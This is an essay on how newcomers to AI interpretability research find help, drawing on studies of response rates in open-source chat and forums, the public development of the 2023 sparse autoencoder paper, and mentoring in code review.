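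Suppose four people reply to the student. One asks whether she left out the first token of each text, because language models often produce very large activations there, which can dominate the training. Another links to a method for restarting inactive features. A third tells her to train for longer, and a fourth objects that a feature that never activates gets no training signal, so more data alone will rarely revive it. None of them has solved her problem, and one was probably wrong, but she now has two things to try and a reason not to spend a week on a longer training run.

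TWIML encourages partial answers like these. It suggests in its code of conduct that members who remember reading something related send a link even if they don't know the solution, since many people who are stuck only need another place to look. The public correction matters at least as much, because nobody would have objected to the third person's advice if they had given it in a private message. Private messages are reasonable for approaching a project leader about joining, as EleutherAI suggests, but they are a risky way to get technical advice from a stranger. Being corrected in front of hundreds of people can be unpleasant, though, and some newcomers will keep quiet to avoid it.

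The student excludes the first tokens, and the number of dead features falls to 900. If she posts this in the channel, the next person who searches for the problem will also find a solution. Two months later somebody else asks about dead features, and she may be the first to reply. She still isn't an expert on sparse autoencoders, but she knows this fault and remembers what it was like not to understand it.

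### Why people answer

EleutherAI doesn't assign anyone to answer strangers' questions, and neither did the developers of Apache, the program that ran more than 60% of the world's websites in early 2000. About twenty volunteers controlled the official version. They refused to provide support because they did not want to be "swamped by a flood of trivial questions". They told users to read a list of common questions, search the archives, and then try the public discussion boards on Usenet, an older network. Other users answered questions there for free.

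Lakhani and von Hippel (2000), in *How Open Source software works*, surveyed participants in one of these newsgroups to find out why people helped others. The usual explanations were altruism, loyalty to the community, reputation, and the hope of getting help in return. Lakhani and von Hippel concluded that these were needed to explain only a small part of what the helpers did.

They reached this conclusion by separating the work of finding a question one can answer from the work of writing the answer. Finding the question took more work, since it meant reading through other people's posts, but helpers did this reading mainly to learn something for themselves. When they found a question they could already answer, they typically spent one to five minutes replying. So most of the work of helping was something they would have done anyway.

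The same thing probably happens on research servers. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI's discussions attract researchers with similar problems in their own work, who then offer suggestions and anecdotes. They add that discussions on the server quickly lead to experiments, which makes people take them more seriously. The chance of gaining a collaborator may be a further motive for answering a good question. The LessWrong commenter, who answered questions to understand the subject better, benefited somewhat from writing as well as reading.

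However, the Apache helpers passed on things they already knew, and in research often nobody knows the answer yet. If Lakhani and von Hippel are right that people help when it takes little effort, a newcomer should easily find out which paper introduced a method or what a common error message means. Help with checking a surprising result should be much scarcer, because it takes an evening rather than five minutes. Lakhani and von Hippel also argue that it makes sense to share information that has little competitive value or that somebody else would reveal anyway. By that reasoning, helpers can share a tip about dead features but may want to keep an idea for their next paper, especially on a server where other groups have taken ideas without credit.

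The Apache study relies partly on what helpers said about their own motives, and it covers one program as it was more than 25 years ago. Still, its account is more convincing than one based on generosity alone, because it explains how busy people can keep helping for years. Lakhani and von Hippel also found that strikingly few people posted, given the millions of Apache sites, and they doubted that the help system would cope with a high volume of questions.

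### How often people get a reply

The closest measurements come from software projects, not AI safety servers. Shi and colleagues downloaded the general room of the busiest community in each of eight fields on the chat service Gitter, collecting 1.4 million messages from 95,416 people. Conversations in a chat room overlap, so they used a program to separate the messages into 173,278 conversations. The first reply came after 220 seconds on average, and 80% of first replies came within 343 seconds.

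The team then read 749 conversations by hand and found that 24% had received no reply. In most rooms, the most common pattern was a direct answer, sometimes after the people replying had discussed the question among themselves. Less often, people suggested one solution after another until something worked, which took an hour on average.

The true share of unanswered questions in these rooms was probably higher than 24%. Shi and colleagues sampled messages at random and traced the conversation around each one, so a conversation with ten messages was ten times as likely to be included as a question that nobody answered. They also discarded conversations full of typing errors or code, and people may well ignore such messages more often.

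Ehsan and colleagues covered 709 Gitter rooms over more than four years. They counted 708,294 messages that started a discussion and 420,857 that got no response, so 37% of the total went unanswered. This probably overstates the share of questions that went unanswered. Their program usually looked only a few messages ahead for a reply, so it could miss a late one in a busy room, and some of the messages without a response may not have been questions. For a typical software room, the true share may be between a quarter and a little over a third.

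Ehsan and colleagues read 384 discussions in which somebody had replied to the opening message, and judged that about 80% had resolved the question. If 63% of opening messages get a reply and 80% of those are resolved, then only about half of all opening messages lead to a solution.

Forums are a slower medium and offer a useful comparison. Software projects that keep their code on GitHub can open a question forum there. *GitHub Discussions* (2021) reports that 24% of ordinary users' questions in these forums received no response, and that the median wait for a first response was 8.5 hours. *Characterizing User Behaviors in Open-Source Software User Forums* (2022) reports a median of 10.83 hours across the forums of four programs, ranging from about three hours for the reference manager Zotero to 23 hours for the video player VLC.

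| Study | Where people asked | Share with no reply | Time to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Eight Gitter rooms | 24% of 749 conversations | 220 seconds (mean) |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 709 Gitter rooms | 37% of about 1.1 million opening messages | – |
| *GitHub Discussions* | Project forums on GitHub | 24% of 6,556 users' questions | 8.5 hours (median) |
| *Characterizing User Behaviors in Open-Source Software User Forums* | Forums of four programs | – | 10.83 hours (median) |

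Chat seems to be much faster than a forum but no more reliable. A question in a chat room tends to get an answer within minutes or not at all, perhaps because it soon scrolls out of sight. The longest wait Shi and colleagues recorded was 21 minutes, although the program that sorted the messages may have failed to match some later replies to their questions. Somebody who has heard nothing after a day should probably ask again. Shi and colleagues recommend doing this for questions posted during a room's quiet hours.

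Discord servers can avoid some of this by giving each question its own thread. Members do this in a help channel for VRChat, a social virtual reality platform. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) counts 8,482 opening questions in that channel and 73,302 further messages, or nearly nine per question. That suggests an active channel, but the average doesn't show how many questions got no reply.

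The people who answer are also a minority. In the eight rooms that Shi and colleagues studied, between 51% and 82% of participants started conversations but never replied to anyone else's. In three of the rooms, the network of replies centred on a single person, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a community could fail if that person left.

These figures will not transfer directly to a research server. Most people in software rooms ask how to use a program or why it has failed, and somebody usually knows the answer. The LessWrong commenter's same-day answers were slow by Gitter's standards, but a question about what researchers think of an idea takes longer to answer than one about an error message.

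### Whether to turn basic questions away

Basic questions are the quickest to answer, but the Apache study suggests a reason for a server to discourage them. If experts read a channel mainly to learn, a question they have seen fifty times gives them no reason to come back. Once most of the messages are like that, experts may stop reading, leaving nobody to answer the hard questions. The danger is greater at EleutherAI than on many servers because it has so few discussion channels that experts can't easily avoid the basic questions. The group says that its community "specifically caters to researchers and research-level discussion".

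On this view, the rule also helps newcomers. They can learn by lurking only if there are researchers to watch, and on a beginners' server they will find people who expect basic questions and have time to answer them.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In its account of its 2022 lull, EleutherAI does not say that an influx of beginners drove the experts away. Basic questions may not clog a channel for long, either, since Ehsan and colleagues found that beginner-level and advanced questions were more likely to be resolved than the rest.

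The main problem with the rule is that newcomers can't tell which questions are basic. The LessWrong commenter, for example, had read about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out what people want by watching what they do. On EleutherAI's server they saw far more discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. They asked whether the two were the same and, if not, what people thought of inverse reinforcement learning. The answer to the first question can be found in a textbook. The second is about why a research field has lost interest in an idea, which is hard to look up, and experts might well disagree about it. A newcomer who had to remove the basic question before posting would already need to know the answer.

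A rule like this may also discourage people careful enough to read the FAQ from posting, without stopping those who never read rules from asking whether anyone knows about sparse autoencoders. People who never post don't find out what they have misunderstood, because nobody can correct them.

The community also loses out when it doesn't see newcomers' questions. In *What We're No Longer Seeing*, the team behind stdlib, an open-source library for scientific computing, argues that open-source communities have always relied on seeing newcomers struggle to notice and welcome them. The team is worried that newcomers now take many of those problems to chatbots, but a rule against asking could hide newcomers in the same way. A project leader who has never seen anyone struggle with the instructions won't know that the instructions are bad, or that someone is available who might like to fix them.

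A separate beginners' channel, like the one EleutherAI had for alignment, answers some of these objections. People can ask questions there without interrupting anyone, and helpers can move the difficult ones elsewhere. But the channel works only if some experts read it, and the Apache study gives reason to doubt that they will, since they would learn little from doing so.

EleutherAI sends its beginners to the fast.ai server, which has nearly the opposite rule. The rule, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, is that members should never try to impress others with their knowledge, but instead with their "desire to learn, and desire to help others learn". A basic question can lower a newcomer's standing on a research server because it reveals what they don't know, but under fast.ai's rule it counts in their favour. Members can also earn respect by patiently answering questions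 about material they only learned last month. Since they don't have to be experts to do this, the server should have plenty of helpers.

But the helpers are mostly fellow learners, since the rule itself describes the server as a place "surrounded by peers." They can explain how to train a network, and perhaps how a sparse autoencoder works. They are less likely to know whether 3,400 dead features are normal, and they may all share the same misunderstanding. Newcomers who want to do research will therefore need to return to a server like EleutherAI's, and the FAQ includes no test for when they are ready. They can return while they are still beginners. A student can ask about the method at fast.ai and about her puzzling result at EleutherAI in the same week.

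## A paper developed in a public channel: the sparse autoencoder project of 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) presents a method for finding units inside a language model that people can interpret. The five researchers discussed part of the work in public channels on EleutherAI's server and posted results as they went along, so readers can follow the project from its start and see some of the help they received. Much of that help came from one experienced researcher.

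### One neuron, several meanings

A single neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. As a result, looking at which text makes each neuron active often fails to show what the model is doing. Cunningham and colleagues started from the hypothesis that polysemanticity is caused by superposition, in which a model that has to represent more things than it has neurons gives each thing a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they seldom interfere as long as only a few are active at once.

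A model with only two neurons could represent French text by the pattern (1, 0), legal terms by (0, 1) and apostrophes by (0.6, 0.8). An apostrophe with a strength of 5 would then produce the activations (3, 4). Anyone watching only the first neuron would see it respond to both French and apostrophes.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns, called features, from the activations alone. It takes a list of activations x and assigns a strength c to each feature in its dictionary. It then multiplies each feature by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the features to minimise

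loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features, and α sets its size. All features have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the features longer and the strengths smaller.

The autoencoder could rebuild (3, 4) exactly as either 3 × French plus 4 × legal terms, or 5 × apostrophe. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature that was really present. But the autoencoder will tend to underestimate how active a feature is, because a strength of 4.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, which add up to slightly less than 0.5.

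### From an interim report to a paper

The project built on other people's unfinished work. On 13 December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim report. They had generated artificial activations from known features, using twice as many features as dimensions, and were slightly surprised that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered the features. Their results on a small language model were much less clear, but they published so that other people could start using the method. Tristan Hume, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, commented that his team had been working on very similar things.

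Conjecture's code was proprietary. On 2 June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs released an open version of the artificial-data experiments in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Sharkey had answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné had supplied some of the code for generating data. They asked anyone interested in similar work to let them know. Two weeks later, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they reported also reproducing a follow-up experiment on tiny language models. The same day, Robert Huben, who later co-wrote the paper, posted an explanation of the interim report with small numerical examples.

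In July they moved on to Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the paper. Riggs (2023), in *Tentatively found 600+ monosemantic features in a small LM*, described one feature that responded to dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses them to mark mathematics. He had first looked at the text that activated the feature most, but worried that this might be misleading. So he took a short phrase ending in a dollar sign, put every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary in front of it, and checked which ones changed the activation. Those that lowered it most had more to do with money, as he had expected.

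Twelve days later, Cunningham (2023) posted *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a first attempt to measure how interpretable the features were. In one part of the model they scored no higher than ordinary neurons. Cunningham published this disappointing result and explained that neurons could score well by staying active through a whole passage, even when nobody could explain why their activity rose and fell within it. When he scored the highly activating passages and the random ones separately, the learned features did better on both. The finished paper includes little about the initial result or how he resolved it.

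The paper followed in September, and on the 21st the team posted a summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, in which it mentioned four months of effort by three main researchers. In a companion post, *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, Riggs and Ewart (2023) listed ideas they had not yet tried. Both posts included an invitation to #unsupervised-interp, a channel in the interpretability section of EleutherAI's server, where the team was discussing its research.

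Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder paper two weeks later. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben wrote that both teams had followed the interim report's lead, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, since each project served as a check on the other. The project was still able to publish its paper, even though it had worked in public and a much richer group was pursuing the same idea. Sharkey later estimated that the interim report had saved this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months.

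### What the paper found

To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it to describe what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the learned features scored well above ordinary neurons, random directions and the results of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Scores also varied widely among individual features. The first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and even the best of them hardly had a single meaning, since GPT-4 described it as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

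The team also tested whether features affected what the model wrote. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives somebody a snack, a model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of Bob, then copied feature strengths from that run into the original one. They needed fewer edits to move the prediction towards "Vanessa" with these features than with one of the statistical methods.

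However, the dictionaries missed a good deal of the information in the model's activations. When the team replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The method's great advantage for an open community was that one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the conference version at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

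Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). But researchers disagree about how much the features reveal. Critics argued in 2025, in a paper cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), that sparse autoencoders do not find "canonical units of analysis". EleutherAI's Nora Belrose co-wrote another paper arguing that transcoders, a related tool, are better for interpretability. Researchers were still trying to improve sparse autoencoders in 2026, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

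### Supervision and the channel

The project seems only a partial example of distributed mentorship. Three of the five authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and the paper thanks more than a dozen people for advice or feedback. But Sharkey, the paper's last author, later called it "a project which I supervised". Cunningham was in the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that gives people new to AI safety research a mentor, and the paper's acknowledgements say that the programme greatly helped him.

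| Help | Who gave it | How it reached the project |
|---|---|---|
| The method and the first experiments | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | A public post |
| Answers during the replication | Sharkey | Unknown |
| Supervision | Sharkey | Direct collaboration |
| Discussion of early results | Belrose, Ewart and Huben | Probably EleutherAI's server |
| Picking out the dollar-sign feature | Wes Gurnee | Unknown |
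| Pressure to study that feature more rigorously | Neel Nanda | Unknown |
| Computing power | CoreWeave | EleutherAI |
| Feedback on drafts of the paper | Stella Biderman and others | Unknown |
| Related papers the team had missed | A reader named Scott | A public comment |

The "unknown" entries matter because Riggs and Cunningham thanked people briefly and rarely mentioned where a conversation had taken place. Nanda may have commented in the channel, in a private message or on a call. The best evidence for the channel is a sentence from July in which Riggs thanked EleutherAI for hosting the project's discussions and Belrose, Ewart and Huben for useful discussions.

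Ewart and Huben later became authors. By 17 July, Cunningham was thanking both for their work on the project and recommending Huben's explanation to readers who needed background. The team doesn't explain in its posts how either joined, and Huben may already have been involved when he wrote the explanation. If he wasn't, it would fit legitimate peripheral participation, because explaining a result that others are trying to extend is a good first task for a newcomer.

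The public posts attracted little advice while the work was under way. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the subject, lists no comments on either replication and one on each of the July posts. Any guidance the project received from strangers that summer came through other channels.

The clearest case of help from a stranger came after the paper was out, when a forum reader noticed an omission that a supervisor could also have caught. Scott commented under the summary that the paper seemed to have no section on related work, and listed several papers that the team might have overlooked. An author replied that he had seen almost none of them, which suggested "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add more background. The paper now has a related work section, which cites three of the works on Scott's list.

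Help also went from the less experienced researchers to the supervisor. In the interim report, Sharkey and his co-authors had divided the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary. This weakened the penalty on each feature as the dictionary grew, so they had to search for a new value of α every time they changed its size. A commenter had suspected a problem like this soon after the report appeared, and one of the authors had replied that dividing was a practical choice. Sharkey later called that choice "pretty silly" and said that, as far as he could remember, Riggs had identified the problem while working on the 2023 paper. The commenter was right, but Sharkey seems to have been persuaded only by someone who was running the experiments.

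The project seems closer to ordinary supervision in an unusually open place than to mentorship by a crowd. One experienced researcher, Sharkey, supplied the original idea, answered questions about it and supervised the paper. The server gave the team somewhere to talk, access to computing power and people interested in the results. Grants supported Riggs and Huben, so they weren't simply volunteers doing research around unrelated jobs. Sharkey's supervision may have begun with the questions he answered for the replication, in which case openness helped the team find a supervisor, but neither he nor the others described how the arrangement came about.

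### What the project offered other people

In September 2023, the project's list of future work included practical advice for newcomers as well as ideas. Riggs and Ewart warned anyone searching for features to allow for the large activations on a text's first token. They also described a change to the training method that they had left out of the paper. It improved the reconstructed model's predictions but made the reconstruction itself less accurate. They said they had trouble getting more complicated autoencoders to train at all.

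The list divided the subject into projects small enough for one person, such as comparing which features are active with and without worked examples in a prompt, or looking for a better measure of interpretability than inspecting ten random features. Riggs called his suggestions "half-baked" and addressed the invitation to researchers who had ideas for using sparse autoencoders, not to complete beginners.

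In the public comments, a reader asked whether the team planned to release trained autoencoders for openly available models. An author said they would, for at least the two Pythia models in the paper, and that they were tidying up their code. The reader then suggested a better place in the model to collect the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Training on activations from there would make it clear which head a feature belonged to. A further reply offered some autoencoders that were already online, along with a notebook for interpreting them and simple training code.

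Another commenter wanted to get involved and promised to get in touch through the Discord channel. The comments don't show whether that person did, or how many others tried to join and got no answer. In the instructions for *sparsify* (2024), a program for training sparse autoencoders, EleutherAI invites people who want to help to a sparse autoencoder channel on the same server.

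## Two open interpretability communities, one built on projects and one on software

An experienced researcher supervised the sparse autoencoder team. Most people who want to try interpretability research have no such supervisor, but two other communities offer partial substitutes. Members of the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord form small project teams and read papers together. The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack is for users of a few shared research software tools, and a newcomer's question there may reach the person who wrote the tool.

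### A server for people without a project

The Discord server began in early 2023 for people who couldn't get into AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects. The camp's most popular project was about how transformers, the networks behind most language models, carry out searches. In *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, the server's founder wrote that 46 people had made this project their first choice. The founder also cited Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, who had said that a lack of project proposals was among the main bottlenecks.

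The founder thought that many interpretability projects needed little experience, and that anyone with basic computer science skills could probably learn the rest along the way. *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the makers of TransformerLens, a program that many interpretability researchers use, is just as encouraging. It tells newcomers that the usual reason nobody has solved a problem yet is that "there aren't enough people". Gunness is less optimistic, and thinks people should be able to reimplement a paper before they try to write one. The 46 first choices are evidence of interest, but they don't show how many of those people could have done the work.

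Members of the new server could propose projects and form teams, with guidance from other researchers in the area. The founder offered to lead the first team, which would study algorithm distillation. This method trains a model on records of another program's learning so that the model itself learns to improve. The founder admitted having little experience organizing communities and hoped that better organizers would eventually take over.

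Neel Nanda commented that people looking for a project could use his list of 200 open problems in interpretability, which MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* also recommends. The founder replied that the server already linked to it. The founder thought the server lacked a way to get all the interested people working on those problems. The camp therefore seems to have had enough questions but too few people to organize projects.

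Another commenter asked why anyone needed a new server when EleutherAI's had over 22,000 members and active interpretability channels. Someone replied that EleutherAI's server was good for keeping up with AI safety but not for running small projects, which needed "a smaller but more dedicated community". The founder agreed and added that EleutherAI discouraged beginner questions, whereas people could use the new server to share learning resources and get advice.

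The first of these reasons weakened within months, because Cunningham, Riggs and their colleagues were by then discussing a small interpretability project in EleutherAI's channels. But they had already replicated someone else's results and had Sharkey's help, and the founder wanted to reach people without that experience or help.

The founder would consider the server a success if it led to some projects that wouldn't otherwise have happened, even if it then died out and the teams moved to private servers. That would have been good for the teams, but later newcomers would have had nothing to watch. It is unclear what became of the algorithm distillation project. In *Reading Group*, an undated page on the Mechanistic Interpretability Website, the community claims that many members have formed "fruitful partnerships" through the server's reading group, but the page doesn't name any projects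 or papers.

It would not be surprising if most of the early projects had failed. In *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, Gunness writes that people on research servers abandon many projects very early, often because members stop taking part or because the person who proposed the project wanted to post an idea rather than do the research. Gunness adds that a paper usually needs at least one fairly skilled person to lead it, because otherwise the others don't know what to do or produce biased results. Putting interested people in the same channel doesn't provide such a leader.

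### The reading group

The server is still best known for its weekly reading group, which the community's website places "at the heart of our community". *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group*, an open invitation from September 2023, says that the group had been running for 22 weeks, which suggests it began around the end of April. Each week the organizers shortlisted four or five papers, members voted, and the group discussed the winner the following week. Sessions were on Wednesdays and usually lasted an hour.

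That September the group was reading a paper on influence functions, a way to estimate which training texts most affected a model's output, and one of its authors, Juhan Bae, agreed to join them to answer questions. The invitation described such visits as occasional. More than a year after the group started, the community said on its website that it prioritizes inviting authors.

As in EleutherAI's interpretability reading group, newcomers can question an author directly, which is especially valuable in a community with few senior members. But the author won't be there to help if a member's experiment fails a month later.

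Beginners may not be able to follow the paper that the majority votes for. Meetings are at 5 p.m. GMT, which is mid-morning in California but 10:30 p.m. in India, so some people can't attend. The organizers had begun to record some sessions and publish automatic transcripts, so people who miss those sessions can still learn from them, though they can't ask the author questions.

Both accounts of the group come from people who run it, and neither gives attendance figures.

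### How skilled the members are

In 2025, Gunness ran a quick poll of skill levels on a server identified in the essay only as "the mech interp research server". This may well be the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord, but other servers also have interpretability channels. The last category, which combined several skill levels, contained 34% of the respondents. It could have included complete beginners in Python, though Gunness doubted that it did.

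Gunness also warns that lurkers probably didn't answer. If lurkers are mostly less experienced than the people who post, the poll overstates the members' skill. But some experts lurk too, and a quick poll won't reach them. The poll is too rough to show whether a server like this has enough experienced people to guide the rest.

In notes on a later copy of the essay *On openscience in online spaces*, Gunness supports the main argument for turning basic questions away, which is that experts leave when very active newcomers lower the quality of discussion. This is one member's impression, but it is a serious worry for a server meant to welcome the people EleutherAI turned away.

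### Asking the person who wrote the program

The Slack has a different way of bringing newcomers and experts together. Three tools account for much of the help there:

- TransformerLens loads an openly available language model and lets researchers record or change its internal activations while it runs. Nanda created it, and TransformerLens now names Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson as its maintainers.
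- SAELens is a program for training and analysing sparse autoencoders.
- Neuronpedia is a website where people can look at the features of published sparse autoencoders and the text that activates them.

Beginners and experts use the same tools and run into the same bugs. Maintainers therefore have a reason to answer beginners as well as experts, because a beginner's question may reveal a bug that would later affect an expert.

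According to a 2024 copy of the TransformerLens instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms, users should first search the existing issues (public bug reports and requests for changes) and open a new one if nobody has reported the problem. The maintainers reserve the Slack for "higher bandwidth discussions", such as whether to support an important new use.

The Slack was still in use as a help desk in 2026. Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact* directs quick questions to two Slack channels, bug reports to GitHub, and proposals for collaboration to email. The documentation for Decode Research's *SAELens* also refers users to the Slack if they have trouble loading an autoencoder from another program. These pages show that the tools' makers still expect someone to answer there, but not how often anyone does. Only members can read the workspace, so the best examples of how maintainers answer come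 from public forums.

Some of these answers are very short. *All of magnetoid's Comments + Replies*, an index of one user's forum posts, contains a question from someone who was trying to replicate results on Meta's model Llama 3, which TransformerLens didn't seem to support. Nanda replied that a new release had just added support, and explained how to install it. The user could continue the replication, but probably didn't learn much about interpretability from the exchange.

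Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote SAELens and co-founded Decode Research, the organization behind it, answered many such questions on LessWrong. He told one person that sparse autoencoders are specific to a model, so studying Pythia requires autoencoders trained on Pythia. In the comments on *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, he answered three questions from someone interested in having the site host their autoencoders. He explained how the team loads an autoencoder and chooses text to run it on, and estimated that adding a new one would take a week or two.

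When somebody else wanted to download Neuronpedia's data automatically, Bloom pasted in an explanation that the site's creator, Johnny Lin, had recently written for another user. Bloom also invited the questioner to ask similar questions in the Slack. Lin's explanation helped a second person only because Bloom remembered it. Questions asked in the Slack probably get quicker replies from more people, but somebody searching the web for the same problem won't find them.

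Old answers can also mislead. TransformerLens' *Contributing*, a 2026 guide for contributors, warns that version 3.0 replaces the component on which users had built their code, and that the maintainers will remove the old one in the next major version. A newcomer who finds a helpful reply from 2023 may learn to use a component that will soon be gone.

### When the answer is about the research

Bloom's most instructive reply was about research rather than how to use a tool. A LessWrong author had trained sparse autoencoders on OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers already knew how to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The author had looked for autoencoder features that matched the probes, found few, and concluded that current methods might miss most of the interesting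 features in a language model.

Bloom first asked how well the model played when the autoencoder's output replaced its real activations, since a poor autoencoder would be weak evidence about the method. He worried that having about 122 features active at a time might be too many to interpret. He also questioned two design choices, one of which was leaving out a constant term that had sometimes made a big difference in his own work.

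His main objection was that the features might be there in a different form, because the penalty for using many features encourages an autoencoder to represent combinations. For example, suppose the model represents two facts, A and B, as patterns at right angles. When both are present with strength 1, an autoencoder with one feature for each fact needs a total strength of 2. A single feature for "A and B" points halfway between the two patterns, so it can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This makes the penalty smaller, so training favours the combined feature. The feature for A then comes on only when B is absent, and no single feature tracks A in every position.

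The author could test this. If Bloom was right, a classifier using several autoencoder features together should recover the state of the board, even though no single feature did. Bloom said he would be very excited if somebody tried it. He also told the author that the post was well written but that its boldest claim went too far, and he linked to a related paper.

A reply like this must have taken far longer than the one to five minutes that the Apache helpers typically spent on an answer. But Bloom and a colleague had already trained autoencoders on the same model, so he knew, for instance, that the training took only about ten minutes. Lakhani and von Hippel's explanation still fits fairly well, because he had done most of the work behind his answer for himself. Even so, he began another long reply by saying that he was short of time that week and that what followed was more or less a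 stream of consciousness.

### How a code change becomes a lesson

Users can also learn from maintainers by trying to fix a tool. On GitHub, they can submit a change to its code as a pull request. A maintainer then reviews the change by reading the code, commenting on it and deciding whether to accept it.

The makers of SAELens, for instance, invite users to write a loader, a short piece of code that imports autoencoders from another program, and to contribute it if it works well. A student might write a loader that runs without errors but produces poor reconstructions. A maintainer could then explain that the other program subtracts a constant from the activations before it looks for features. Her loader skips this step, so the features respond wrongly because they were trained on the shifted activations. She would correct one line and know what to check the next time an autoencoder performs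 worse than reported.

If the maintainer had fixed the line himself, or had only written "this is wrong", she would have learned much less, because the explanation is what teaches. But a busy maintainer doesn't have to write one. Of six consecutive TransformerLens pull requests from early 2025 listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, only one shows any comments. Three of the six came from Meyer, the maintainer. The one with comments came from the account hijohnnylin, presumably Lin's, so even that discussion was probably between two people who build tools. Six pull requests are far too few to generalize from, and reviewers may have talked elsewhere.

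One beginner seems to have become a maintainer by this route. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Anthony Duong, 2024) describes his first contribution to open-source software, a project for an introductory alignment course in which he had about four weeks to fix known faults in the program. SourcePulse's 2026 summary of the other program, *SAELens by decoderesearch*, lists an Anthony Duong as one of its four maintainers. If this is the same person, he is a very good example of legitimate peripheral participation, since he began with small repairs and ended up responsible for a tool that other researchers depend on.

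The route may be harder now. Gunness thinks that since the arrival of AI models such as Claude, many issues that projects label as suitable for beginners probably require a week or two of reading the code first. But there is also more code to work on. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he was publishing the site's code, so users can now propose fixes as well as report bugs.

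### Measuring mentoring in code review

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of interpretability tools teach people. The closest measurement is from *A Case Study of Implicit Mentoring, Its Prevalence, and Impact in Apache* (Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), which examined 107,895 pull requests in 37 projects of the Apache Software Foundation. The foundation grew out of the web server that Lakhani and von Hippel studied. The pull requests had 511,314 comments, excluding those by the people who had submitted the changes.

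Feng and colleagues looked for what they call implicit mentoring, where a reviewer gives a suggestion, an instruction or help with an error and explains why. They labelled 384 randomly chosen comments by hand and used them to train a program to label the rest. In tests against the hand labels, the program found 90% of the mentoring comments, and 87% of the comments it marked as mentoring were correct.

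The program found at least one mentoring comment on 27.4% of pull requests. It classified about 14% of all comments as mentoring, and 63% of commenters had written at least one of these.

The standard for an explanation was low, however. One comment that counted as mentoring told the contributor to run a tool before submitting because it would have revealed the problem. A comment that listed a missing header and a missing test and ended "No idea what this is fixing" did not count. The first comment is more useful than the second, but it teaches little. The program's training sample was also small. If 14% of its comments were mentoring, it included only about 55 examples.

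In a follow-up paper, *Implicit Mentoring* (2022), Feng and colleagues looked at who was mentoring whom. Two-thirds of the pull requests with mentoring had a single mentor, 22% had two and 11% had three or more. This is some of the best evidence for distributed mentorship outside fan fiction, because it counts explanations rather than praise. But only about 9% of all pull requests received explanations from more than one person.

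Mentors were not always senior to the people they helped:

| Mentor's experience in the project, compared with the contributor's | Share of mentoring comments |
|---|---|
| More than six months longer | 49.9% |
| Within six months | 34.4% |
| More than six months shorter | 15.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that mentoring of this kind isn't limited to experienced people. That may be too strong, since someone new to a project may have been programming for years. When they compared the number of pull requests instead, the mentor had made more than the contributor in 66% of cases. *Being a Mentor in open source projects*, another study of Apache, found that less experienced volunteers were less likely to take on the role of mentor. People may be willing to explain one thing they know well before they are willing to take responsibility for a beginner.

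The evidence that mentoring helped is weaker. Feng and colleagues compared each contributor's most complex change and found that people who had received at least one mentoring comment had written somewhat more complex code than people who had received none. But people who submit more changes have more chances both to write something complex and to receive a mentoring comment, so the difference could appear even if the comments taught nobody anything. In their survey, 86% of the developers who had received implicit mentoring were satisfied with it, but only 6% of the people they contacted had replied, and one dissatisfied respondent gave "public shame" as the reason.

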